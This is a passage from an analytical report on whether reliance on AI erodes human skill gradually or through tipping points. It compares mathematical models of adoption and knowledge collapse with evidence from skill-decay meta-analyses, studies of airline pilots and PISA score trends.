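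Suppose half the population uses AI and η is 0. Average skill is 0.5, and in the simpler version an unaided worker earns 0.5. In a version where each person has their own skill level, and skills change about as quickly as people change their way of working, unaided workers have an average skill of 0.75 and AI users 0.25. Unaided work therefore earns 0.75, so an AI user who compares earnings has less reason to stay with AI.

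The strength of this protection depends on ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people change their way of working. It reduces the effect of skill loss by a factor of 1 + ρ, and the condition for tipping becomes approximately

b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

With ρ at 1, the left-hand side falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Tipping is still possible, but only when the benefit of AI is between about 0.79 and 0.96. Once ρ exceeds about 2.76, the condition fails and the tipping point disappears. Above that value, a small change in the benefit of AI always produces a continuous change in adoption and average skill.

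Frigerio and colleagues also show how to express ρ in calendar time. It is about 0.69 times the period over which people typically keep to one way of working, divided by the time an unpractised skill takes to halve. They cite estimates that cognitive skills halve in weeks to months without practice. For a skill that halves in two months, ρ is close to zero and the wide range applies if people reconsider how they work every few days. If they keep to one way of working for more than about eight months, there is no tipping point under the baseline settings.

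A population that rarely changes its habits is therefore less likely to tip as a whole. But its members' skills also diverge, because some practise for long periods while others hardly practise at all. An employer trying to prevent a collective collapse of skill by discouraging frequent switching could end up with a workforce split between experts and people who can do little without automation.

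In this model, more varied AI output makes AI-assisted work more distinctive, which benefits the people who use AI, but it also weakens the crowding that would otherwise push people back to unaided work.

| Version of the model | AI benefit at which adoption jumps | AI benefit at which adoption falls back |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the average skill | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| Individual skills (ρ = 1) | 0.96 | 0.79 |
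| Individual skills and more varied AI output | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Greater variety mainly changes how far the benefit of AI has to fall before people return to working without it, and has little effect on the point at which they adopt it en masse.

The inequality with 8*m* also assumes that each additional AI user adds the same crowding cost. If the cost grows slowly at first and then quickly, a population can jump from unaided work to partial use of AI. If it grows quickly and then levels off, the jump is from partial to almost universal use. Both jumps can occur even where the inequality rules out tipping, so a population that doesn't satisfy it may still tip.

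The same technology can also affect different kinds of work differently. Frigerio and colleagues cite blind comparisons in which AI responses scored higher than human ones on closed, structured tasks and lower on open-ended ones. They infer that open-ended work is closer to the state with little AI use, and that structured work is near or already past the range where two outcomes are possible. The two kinds of work could therefore tip at different times, even within one profession.

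Simulations of thousands of people support the mathematics, but the model's payoffs and crowding cost don't come from a real workforce. The model also assumes that the AI's performance stays constant and that anyone can copy anyone else. If people mostly copy close colleagues, offices might reach the tipping point one at a time, which a model of a fully mixed population cannot show.

### When shared knowledge collapses

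Acemoglu and colleagues model what a community knows, and assume that good decisions need both general and specific knowledge. General knowledge applies to everybody, such as how a disease works, while specific knowledge applies to one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who has noted every symptom still cannot treat a disease that nobody understands.

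People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something that would mostly help other people. Nobody considers the benefit to others when deciding how hard to work.

In the basic model, AI agents give advice about specific cases but add nothing to general knowledge. Better advice gives people less reason to make an effort, so they contribute less to what the community knows. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The next generation therefore inherits less general knowledge, finds its own effort less rewarding, and contributes still less.

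Some evidence supports the first part of this loop, in which people contribute less to shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow as people turned to generative AI for help, and a similar pattern on Wikipedia for subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These findings do not show that the decline reinforces itself until little shared knowledge is left.

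### Elastic effort and the accuracy threshold

Whether the loop leads to collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people respond when the reward for effort falls. The critical elasticity is 4. At that value, a 10% fall in the reward makes people reduce their effort by about a third.

The number comes from the case where a community has very little general knowledge left. The effort needed to maintain that knowledge is proportional to its square, so half the knowledge takes a quarter of the effort. The effort people make is proportional to knowledge raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, halving knowledge halves effort, which is more than enough to maintain what remains, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, less than the quarter needed, and knowledge keeps declining.

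If the elasticity is below 4, any community with some general knowledge converges to the same positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level, but there is no collapse at a finite accuracy. If the elasticity is above 4, there are two possibilities:

- **Below a critical accuracy,** the community can end with either high general knowledge or none. An unstable level in between divides the two outcomes, and better AI raises it, so a community needs more knowledge to stay safe.
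- **Above the critical accuracy,** the high-knowledge outcome no longer exists. General knowledge disappears however much of it the community had at the start.

Long-run knowledge can therefore fall abruptly as AI accuracy passes the critical value. That value also varies by setting. It is higher where people share what they learn more widely, and where general and specific knowledge are more valuable in combination. But in very large communities, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge. To tolerate AI that is twice as accurate, a group of a thousand would have to grow to roughly a million.

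Accuracy here means statistical precision, the inverse of the variance of the AI's errors. It has no upper limit and cannot be converted into a fraction of expert performance, so even a measured value for this threshold would neither confirm nor contradict a threshold of 0.85.

### The best AI is not the most accurate one

More accurate advice helps people immediately but harms them later by reducing what the community knows. Acemoglu and colleagues show that long-run welfare peaks at a limited level of accuracy and falls beyond it, provided that people start with some minimum of information about their own cases.

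In the model, the benefit of extra accuracy shrinks quickly because a prediction only has to be close enough. Raising precision from 1 to 4 increases the chance of a good enough answer from 68% to 95%. Raising it from 4 to 9 adds less than five percentage points. Suppose a decision succeeds only if both its general and its specific parts are good enough. With a precision of 4 for each, the chance of success is 91%. If better AI raises specific precision to 9 but general precision falls to 1, the chance drops to 68%, even though the advice on each case is nearly perfect.

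As AI accuracy rises, welfare starts to fall before knowledge collapses. In very large communities with an elasticity of 5, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is about five sixths of the critical accuracy, at which knowledge collapses. A regulator who let AI approach the critical accuracy would already have gone too far. Welfare also peaks and then falls as accuracy rises when the elasticity is below 4, so the case for limiting accuracy does not depend on a tipping point.

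The moratorium and cap on AI agents mentioned earlier follow from this result, with the cap set at the best accuracy. The moratorium makes people rely on their own learning until general knowledge can sustain itself under the cap. It works only if enough knowledge remains at the start, because below a certain level, knowledge would keep disappearing even if the regulator suppressed AI advice completely.

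The model by Acemoglu and colleagues has a weak point in its assumption that only people produce general knowledge. They acknowledge that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in games, algorithm design and formal mathematical proofs. When they add this source of knowledge to the model, the worst outcome is a low level of general knowledge instead of none. Total collapse is therefore less plausible in mathematics than in fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive.

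They also consider AI that helps communities pool what people learn. Knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes extremely accurate, unless this benefit grows fast enough to make up for the lost effort. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity of effort for any profession, so it does not show which professions, if any, have an elasticity above 4.

### Related models

Three other models from 2026 add ways in which skill and reliance can interact. Krakauer's model has a threshold in tool availability that rises with training. It also has a population version in which, according to Frigerio and colleagues, people choose between outsourcing a task and learning to do it themselves, and a whole population can become locked in.

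*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, by Solé, Ruffini, Castaldo and colleagues, treats language model use as something that spreads from person to person. As Frigerio and colleagues summarise it, this spread can produce two stable outcomes and lasting dependence when it also changes how well people think unaided. Social contact can therefore be enough to cause tipping, even if people don't compare earnings.

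In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral model workers who each choose how much to delegate while their skills grow with practice and fade without it. Frigerio and colleagues report that workers in this model can end up with very different skill levels if AI is a close enough substitute for their own skill. Each worker decides independently, so the workforce can divide in this way without workers imitating one another.

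### What creates a tipping point and what removes it

In all three main models, a loss of skill or knowledge leads to a tipping point only if people are free to respond to it and do so strongly enough. Each model therefore offers ways to remove the tipping point.

| Model | What can tip | What removes the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | One learner's skill | A fixed share of delegation, or AI whose results depend entirely on the user's own skill |
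| Frigerio and colleagues | AI adoption and average skill | Enough skill retained while using AI, strong and steadily growing crowding, or long-lasting work habits |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | A community's general knowledge | An elasticity of effort below 4 |

Huang and Vishnoi's second remedy applies to work such as writing a research paper, where skilled users give the AI better instructions and correct its output. If the result were only as good as what the user could have produced alone, delegation would have no advantage and the loop would stop. As long as the AI adds anything of its own, both outcomes remain possible.

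Studying the AI's answers is a weaker remedy in their model. It raises the skill of people who delegate everything but does not remove the dependent state. When Δ is 2, the AI is at 0.8, and learning from its answers is half as strong as forgetting, these people keep a skill of about 0.27 instead of zero.

In Frigerio and colleagues' model, the tipping point disappears under the baseline settings if permanent AI users would keep at least 73% of full skill. When the model tracks individual skills and ρ is 1, 47% is enough. Tools that make people do part of the reasoning themselves could in principle preserve that much skill without limiting the AI's capability.

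Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that professional standards can make effort less elastic. Doctors have to complete years of training however good the AI's advice is, so effort in medicine cannot fall as freely as in an unregulated field. The critical elasticity is also higher if general knowledge depends less on how hard people work on their own cases. If halving effort reduced a person's contribution to general knowledge by only about 30%, the critical elasticity would be 8 instead of 4.

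Other measures move a tipping point without removing it. Huang and Vishnoi consider making each delegated task feel more burdensome, for example by adding extra steps. On their scale, where complete failure has a loss of 1, an added burden of 0.21 makes an AI at 0.8 only as tempting as one at 0.5. A learner who is as good as the AI seems can then delegate a third of their work instead of a ninth. The added burden would have to reach 0.96 to remove the dependent outcome, and hardly anybody would then use the AI. Their proposed penalty for AI-generated work does less. Even if teachers detected every case, an AI at 0.8 would still be as tempting as one at about 0.55 without a penalty.

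Removing the tipping point from the other two models does not remove the loss, just as fixing the share of delegation does not. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, average skill falls in proportion to AI use whether or not adoption can jump. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model with inelastic effort, general knowledge still declines as AI becomes more accurate, and approaches zero if accuracy grows without limit.

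## The case for gradual decline

The case for gradual decline comes from tests of real people, while the arguments for tipping points come mostly from mathematical models. Psychologists have measured skill loss since the early 1900s, when one investigator learned to type over five months, then retook a typing test after 25 years without practice and again after 50. Later researchers tested soldiers, medical staff and airline pilots. Their results suggest that skill declines gradually over months or years, at a rate that depends on the task and on how often people practise.

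### The forgetting curve

The classic description of this process is the forgetting curve, in which people lose skill quickly soon after they stop practising and then more and more slowly. Suppose a trainee scores 100 on the last day of a course and never uses the skill again. The score might be 80 after one month, 70 after two, 65 after three and 62.5 after four. Each month's loss is half the previous month's, so the score levels off near 60.

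If skill dropped sharply only after a delay, the same trainee might score 99, 98 and 97 in the first three months and 40 in the fourth. An employer who tested people after a month would find almost no loss. On the forgetting curve, the largest loss comes in the first month, so an early test gives the clearest warning.

Reviews of skill research had long suggested that people lose skills quickly at first and then more slowly. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, hoped to check this pattern by combining the results of many experiments. The data were too lopsided for the statistical methods they had planned, so they compared average losses over eight ranges of time.

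### Losses across many experiments

Arthur and colleagues' paper is the meta-analysis of 53 studies that Krakauer summarises. In most of the experiments, people trained on a task, took a test, and took it again after a known period without practice. Excluding outliers, the analysis covers 178 results from 8,719 people. It measures loss in standard deviations, a unit based on the usual spread of scores. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person scores lower than about 84% of people do straight after training.

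| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

Most of the loss appears within the first week, and there is no sign of skills that survive for months and then collapse. The losses in the table don't grow steadily, however, because each row combines different tasks and different people. That is why the average loss is 1.52 standard deviations at two weeks but only about half that a month later, even though people don't recover skills just by waiting. For the same reason, the rise in loss after 90 days is not evidence of a threshold, and only three results cover gaps of more than a year.

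The amount of skill people lose depends heavily on the type of task. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. It fell by 0.32 on tasks that tested speed and 1.00 on those that tested accuracy. The loss was also much smaller when the second test took place under the same conditions as the first (0.94) than when conditions changed (2.07), although only four results came from changed conditions.

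Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important protection against forgetting. Overlearning means practising beyond the point of first success, for example by doing five more trials after the ten it took to get a task right. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of the 178 results included information about overlearning, and the amount of overlearning varied little.

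Skill at fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, declined less than skill at continuous tasks in Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis, but another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found the opposite. Both found larger losses on tasks with greater cognitive demands.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger synthesis, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures and resuscitation. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use. Speed fell by 0.06 a month, as did scores that combine speed and accuracy. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for the combined scores.

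Tatel's doctoral thesis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), gives the predicted losses in more detail. It has the same number of sources and the same monthly rates.

| Months of little or no use | Accuracy | Speed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| 24 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 2.07 |

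These predictions follow straight lines, unlike the forgetting curve. Tatel also tried curves, but they fitted no better for speed or combined scores. A curve did fit better for accuracy, but Tatel rejected it because it implied that unpractised skill would at some point improve. The straight lines start with a loss of 0.14 to 0.58 at time zero, which may reflect a quick early drop that a straight line cannot follow. Even so, the evidence for steady loss is stronger than the evidence for a curve that flattens out.

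Even the straight line is only a rough guide, because the length of the gap explains about 14% of the real variation in the accuracy results, and only 14 of the 493 gaps Tatel examined were longer than a year. Averaging over hundreds of tasks could also hide sudden drops that happen at different times in different skills. The data make it unlikely that most skills collapse after the same number of months, but they don't show that each person's skill fades smoothly.

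People's accuracy fell by about 0.06 standard deviations less per month when they had a few chances to perform the task during the gap. They also retained their skill at real-world tasks better than at artificial laboratory tasks. Both findings are encouraging for workers who use automation, since most of them still do part of their job themselves.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are a better test of skill loss under automation than people who have stopped practising completely. They fly regularly, but an autopilot usually moves the controls and a flight management computer follows the route.

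Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. On average, the pilots had flown 17,844 hours, almost three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from a runway when a landing isn't possible) while the researchers switched off different automated systems.

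The pilots' hand-eye skills were largely intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, turned off. When the pilots flew the arrival with both off, they went off course once in 48 chances and missed an assigned altitude five times in 48, compared with once on autopilot. They had more trouble with speed during the missed approach, missing 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director on and, oddly, only two of 32 with it off.

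The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. They had to use radio beacons, an older method they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio correctly, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged where to begin the missed approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a navigation error.

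The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument faults, then made instruments fail. All but one of the pilots noticed something wrong every time. Even so, 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots resolved that problem with no more than two warnings, while the rest had between four and 13.

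Casner and colleagues connect these errors with attention. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in performance. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the computer does. If so, skill loss depends on how people supervise a machine as well as how much work they give it.

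Recent practice also seems to matter more than a long career. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots on an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Examiners rated the performance of 78% of the pilots as desirable and 22% as noticeably weaker but tolerable. Performance was predicted by the number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month, which ranged from none to ten, but not by their total flying hours. Pilots with more recent practice kept their speed steadier, with a correlation of 0.44 after Ebbatson controlled for total hours.

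*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found a similar pattern in 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

These results fit a gradual decline, in which somewhat less practice means somewhat less skill, but they don't establish one. Both studies compared different pilots instead of following the same pilots over time. Good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, which would produce Ebbatson's correlation even if practice had no effect. The comparison of short-haul with long-haul crews covers only two levels of practice, too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a sharp drop.

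### The 38% failure rate

Park and colleagues write that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after prolonged use of autopilots. To estimate how quickly skill fades in aviation, they treat this as a 38% loss of capability over about 240 months. They credit the 38% figure to "Casner & Schooler". It matches an experiment by Casner and colleagues, with Jonathan Schooler as fourth author, in which six of 16 pilots flew the wrong heading. Seven of the 16 misjudged the missed approach point, which matches the upper end of Park and colleagues' range of 38% to 44%.

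That experiment doesn't measure a loss from an earlier level, because the pilots took the test only once. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if nearly all the pilots would once have passed, and they assume this because the pilots had previously mastered the tasks. The pilots did report considerable training with radio beacons, but some of them might always have made mistakes on a demanding approach to an unfamiliar airport.

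The estimated loss also depends on the task chosen. By the same reasoning, Park and colleagues would have estimated a loss of 6% if they had used radio tuning, which one pilot in 16 got wrong, and 94% if they had counted every pilot who made at least one navigation error. Their monthly forgetting rate of 0.002 corresponds to a constant proportional loss that leaves 62% of a skill after 240 months. The rate would be about 0.00027 for the radio task and 0.0024 for the missed approach point, a ninefold range from a single experiment. With only 16 pilots, even the 38% loss is uncertain, since a true failure rate anywhere from about 18% to 61% could plausibly produce the six failures observed.

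A single test late in a career also can't show how the loss happened. The pilots may have declined a little each year, lost most of the skill soon after they moved to automated aircraft, or lost it abruptly some time later. The experiment supports the view that cognitive flying skills are more fragile than hand-eye skills, but it can't show whether either kind declines gradually.

### Acting before skills collapse

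If skill fades at a roughly known rate, an institution can schedule practice before the loss becomes dangerous. It could not set such a schedule if skill dropped sharply at an unknown threshold. By Tatel's figures, people who hardly use a skill would need a refresher about every three months to keep their average loss of accuracy below half a standard deviation. For speed, the interval would be almost six months.

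Aviation already works partly this way. Casner and colleagues trace US rules on recent flying experience to research on forgetting, including an experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the aircraft's position deteriorated. As Casner and colleagues describe the rules, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but no more than six months if they want to fly on instruments, which is mentally harder.

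These limits apply to everyone, so regulators don't have to wait for a pilot's performance to slip. Regular tests add a second safeguard. All of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed a proficiency check, although some were much weaker than others in the harder exercise that followed.

However, a pilot who flies 60 hours a month on autopilot easily satisfies rules about recent flying without practising much by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration's advice to fly manually more often when workload is low would add practice, but it may not protect the skills most at risk. Casner and colleagues found that steering was already the pilots' strongest skill. A pilot who steers by hand while the computer shows the route on a map gets no practice at navigating without the map. Steering by hand with the flight director on, which 11 of the 16 pilots did at least sometimes, probably isn't enough to keep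 instrument scanning sharp either.

Casner and colleagues therefore recommend separate practice for navigation and fault diagnosis, perhaps on ordinary computers, which can simulate these tasks well enough. The content of the practice also matters. In the experiment, pilots whose regular training had included puzzling instrument readings did no better than those whose training had not, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

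### What slow forgetting leaves open

Supporters of tipping points can accept all these findings. Most forgetting experiments vary how long people go without practice, whereas the models vary how good the machine is or how attractive it is to use. Park and colleagues' own model produces a forgetting curve if delegation stays fixed at 1. The learning term then disappears, and what remains is

dH/dt = −βH

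At the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, a capability of 0.8 falls to 0.44 after 20 steps, 0.24 after 40 and 0.13 after 60. The loss slows from 0.36 over the first 20 steps to 0.11 over the last 20. As in Krakauer's model, gradual fading and a sharp threshold can coexist. The threshold comes from people's choices about delegation, so it would not appear in an experiment that removes those choices by forbidding practice.

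Pilots do have some choice about using automation, and Ebbatson's interviews hint at the loop in which people whose skills have declined delegate more and then lose more skill. Many of the pilots called manual flying a "catch 22" because turning the automation off risked a heavier workload and straying outside the permitted limits, while leaving it on would let their skills decay.

But people can also respond to weakening skills by practising more. In Ebbatson's study, 77% of the pilots believed that automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills, and most of those whom Casner and colleagues surveyed said they sometimes turned the autopilot off to maintain their skills. If this response is stronger than the temptation to delegate, it makes a tipping point less likely. Neither study followed pilots for long enough to establish which is stronger.

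Changes in training could also create a tipping point, even if nobody's skill ever falls abruptly. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings apply to pilots who mastered manual flying first, and might not hold if training puts less emphasis on it. Their volunteers had spent about a quarter of their flying hours, nearly 5,000 on average, in aircraft without a flight management computer. Pilots who start out on automated aircraft won't have that experience.

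Suppose an airline needs ten captains to teach navigation by radio beacon. Each captain's skill fades slowly, and for years the course runs as usual. When the number of captains still able to teach falls below ten, the airline cancels the course, and every later group of pilots starts work without the skill. A study that followed only the captains would record a gradual decline.

Aviation's rules may explain why pilots have not lost more skill. Minimum experience requirements make pilots keep practicing to some extent, whatever they would prefer, and proficiency checks remove pilots whose skills decline too much. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, fixing how much people delegate eliminates the jump. Professions that leave practice to individual choice lack these protections, so the skills pilots have kept are weak evidence about what would happen in those professions.

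## What sets the value 0.85 in the model

Park and colleagues read 0.85 off the curve from their simulation, as the AI capability at which average unaided capability falls fastest. They did not measure it in people, and no formula in their paper produces it.

Every S-shaped curve has a steepest point, whether or not anything collapses there. For example, the capability equation on its own has no jump when delegation is fixed. People settle at a lower capability when delegation is fixed at a higher level, and with the baseline rates this curve is steepest at a delegation of about 0.58. The method used to find K* would therefore give a "critical delegation" of 0.58, even though someone who went from 0.58 to 0.59 would lose less than 0.03 of their capability and would regain it by going back.

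The simulated curve is about four times as steep as that, and the full model has two stable states. But the curve's steepest point only marks where the average agent in one set of runs is tipping fastest, and it could change if the runs started differently.

### The starting point

In the equations, autonomy stays stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower value in their simulation, 0.85, to noise. At every step, each agent's capability shifts at random by about 0.01 and its delegation by about 0.005. They compare this to ecosystems, which random disturbances can tip into a different state before conditions alone would.

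However, the simulated agents become dependent even without noise. At an AI capability of 0.85, the saddle on the boundary is at a human capability of about 0.94 and a delegation of about 0.09. The agents start at around 0.8 and 0.1. Their capability is lower than at the saddle and their delegation is slightly higher, so they start on the side of the boundary that leads to dependence.

The table below shows how much the starting point matters. Its last column was calculated for this report, not taken from the paper. It uses the printed equations with the baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and is accurate to about 0.01. It omits noise, outages and the "scope" setting, which the printed equations do not contain.

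| Starting capability | Starting delegation | AI capability above which skill collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The second row is the simulation's starting point. From there, people recover full skill if AI capability is 0.745 and become dependent if it is 0.75. Just above the critical value, the collapse is easy to miss at first because skill rises from 0.80 to about 0.88 over about the first 45 steps, while delegation rises from 0.10 to 0.16. Skill begins to fall only after that.

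From this starting point, skill collapses at a lower AI capability in the equations than in the simulation, where average capability stays above 0.80 until K reaches 0.80. Noise that pushes agents into collapse early can't explain the simulation's later collapse, so something else in the simulation must be protecting skill. Likely candidates are the outages in 5% of steps, which force everyone to practise, and the scope of 0.7, since Park and colleagues find that a narrower scope raises K*. Noise may still determine what happens to individual agents close to the boundary.

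The paper's supplement contains signs of the same dependence on starting point. In one diagram, people who start at a capability of 0.95 and a delegation of 0.02 keep almost all their skill until AI capability nears 1. Another diagram shows that final capability depends on starting capability, which Park and colleagues present as evidence of two stable states. They also report a threshold of 0.85 ± 0.03 in both the equations and the simulation, but the equations can produce that value only from some starting points.

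The sensitivity tests that keep K* between about 0.82 and 0.92 vary five settings, but not starting capability or starting delegation. In the table, reducing starting delegation from 0.10 to 0.02 raises K* from 0.75 to 0.91, a bigger change than any of the five settings produced. A profession that already delegates a tenth of its work would therefore have a different K* from one that has barely begun, even if their members were equally skilled and forgot equally fast. Park and colleagues cite no data for their starting values of 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for delegation.

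### Measured rates and chosen rates

The forgetting rate, β, is the setting with the most evidence. Park and colleagues estimated it from four studies, at 0.047 per session for students using GPT-4, 0.020 per week for endoscopists, 0.010 per month for people navigating by GPS and 0.002 per month for pilots. The simulation uses 0.03 per step, which seems to be well within that range.

But the four rates are in different units, and a step in the simulation has no fixed length. The endoscopists' rate is about 0.087 per month, more than 40 times the pilots'. Park and colleagues put the whole spread at a factor of about 25, but that figure compares a rate per session directly with a rate per month. Each rate also comes from a single measured loss. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such an estimate has no degrees of freedom, so some value of β would have matched whatever loss the study had found.

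The basin boundary depends on the forgetting rate, β, relative to the learning rate, α, so β alone does not determine it. None of the four studies supplied a learning rate. Park and colleagues set α to 1 when they estimated β and to 0.05 in the simulation. Their later fit to school test scores gave an α of 0.013. β is 60% of α in the simulation and about 31% in the school fit.

The settings that control delegation have even less support. Park and colleagues say a social pressure of 0.5 represents moderate peer effects, and they cite studies in which people lean on AI more over time or accept its mistakes. Those studies support the direction of the effect but do not give a value for γ or δ. Measuring these settings would matter most, because the two stable states appear only when people adjust their own delegation.

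### What the school scores can test

Park and colleagues mainly test their model on scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The average maths score in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. The researchers fitted their capability equation to 102 scores from 15 countries over that period, using each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation. Adoption ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden. The fitted equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.946).

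This fit cannot test K*, because AI capability appears only in the delegation equation, which the researchers did not use. Without that equation, the model has no jump. Even a perfect fit would support the account of learning and forgetting but would not be evidence for the threshold.

Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation, because a student with a phone does not hand 97% of their maths to it. Treating the two as equal gives odd results with the fitted rates. The equation implies that a country's average score would eventually reach about 550 points if adoption stayed at 50%, far above today's OECD average, and about 4 points if it stayed at 90%.

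β is supposed to describe people losing an ability they once had. PISA scores also don't show this kind of loss, because each round tests a new group of 15-year-olds. A lower average means that they learned less maths than earlier groups did, or tried less hard on the test.

Park and colleagues also note that the 5.6% decline in scores is smaller than their model predicts for the scope they fitted. They take this to mean that tools like calculators are in the safe region, and call it a validating prediction. If a close fit and a shortfall both support the model, the scores aren't a very severe test of it.

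### How many parameters the fit uses

Models with more adjustable parameters fit data more easily, so researchers often compare them by BIC, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter. A lower BIC is better. Park and colleagues report a BIC of 521 for their equation, 547 for a model of exponential decay and 541 for a separate straight line for each country. Both alternatives fit the PISA scores more closely, with R² values of 0.961 and 0.981, but they use 16 and 30 parameters. Park and colleagues count only three in their own equation: the learning rate, the forgetting rate and a factor that converts capability into PISA points.

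That count omits the countries' starting scores. The equation describes how capability changes, so it needs a starting level. One shared level would not work, because Indonesia had hardly any internet in 2003 and scored far below Finland, which had a lot. The rival models' parameter counts do include the countries' own baselines, which account for 15 parameters in each model.

With 102 data points, BIC adds about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 102) for each parameter, or 69 for 15 parameters. The table compares the published scores with the scores from two ways of treating all three models alike, assuming that the fits stay the same.

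| Model | BIC as published | Starting scores counted for every model | Starting scores counted for no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' equation | 521 | 590 | 521 |
| Exponential decay | 547 | 547 | 478 |
| Separate straight lines | 541 | 541 | 472 |

If each country's starting level is its first score rather than an estimate, those 15 scores are inputs, and the equation predicts only the other 87. The R² of 0.946 is less impressive for the same reason. Countries differ much more from one another than most of them change over two decades, so a model given each country's starting level will get most of the variation right.

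A second comparison uses only the OECD average, with seven scores and two free parameters for every model. On AIC, a similar measure, the equation beats a straight line by 4.4 and exponential decay by 4.6. It beats logistic decay, a smooth S-shaped decline with no tipping point, by 1.7. Statisticians commonly treat a gap below two as too small to separate models, and a gap of 1.7 means logistic decay has about 43% as much support as the equation.

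The equation also used the history of technology adoption, while the alternatives used only the date. Some of its small lead may therefore come from the adoption figures rather than from how the model treats learning. Seven data points were too few to determine even the learning rate, since values from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted about equally well.

### Other reasons for falling scores

Park and colleagues accept that the pandemic, curriculum reforms, and demographic and economic changes could have lowered scores, but they still suspect technology for three reasons. Average scores had already fallen from 500 to 489 by 2018, before the pandemic. Scores fell more steeply in countries with more internet use. Any other cause would have to follow internet adoption across 15 countries on three continents. They conclude that the results are consistent with their model but cannot establish what caused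 the decline.

The argument about timing is weaker than it looks. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* follows the same 23 countries over time and finds that maths scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018, then fell sharply. The equation's largest error is in 2018, when the actual average was about five points higher than the fitted one. Internet and smartphone use had already been spreading for many years, so if adoption steadily eroded skill, the decline should have started earlier.

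Most of the sharp fall after 2018 came before AI chatbots were in wide use, so it is unlikely to mark the threshold. According to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), the average fell by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022 and by another nine by 2025. Even the best model in early 2022 would have scored well below 0.85 on Park and colleagues' scale, on which GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 a year later.

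The pattern across countries gives their account some support. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that maths scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries and by eight elsewhere between 2015 and 2025. Finland and Sweden, which Park and colleagues single out for high adoption and steep declines, lost 45 and 33 points respectively on the OECD's ten-year trend.

Other countries fit less well. Korea and Japan, both highly connected, lost one and three points, changes too small to distinguish from zero. Park and colleagues cite Indonesia and Türkiye as examples of countries with low adoption and modest gains. On the more recent trend, Indonesia lost 24 points, the same as the OECD average, while Türkiye gained 35.

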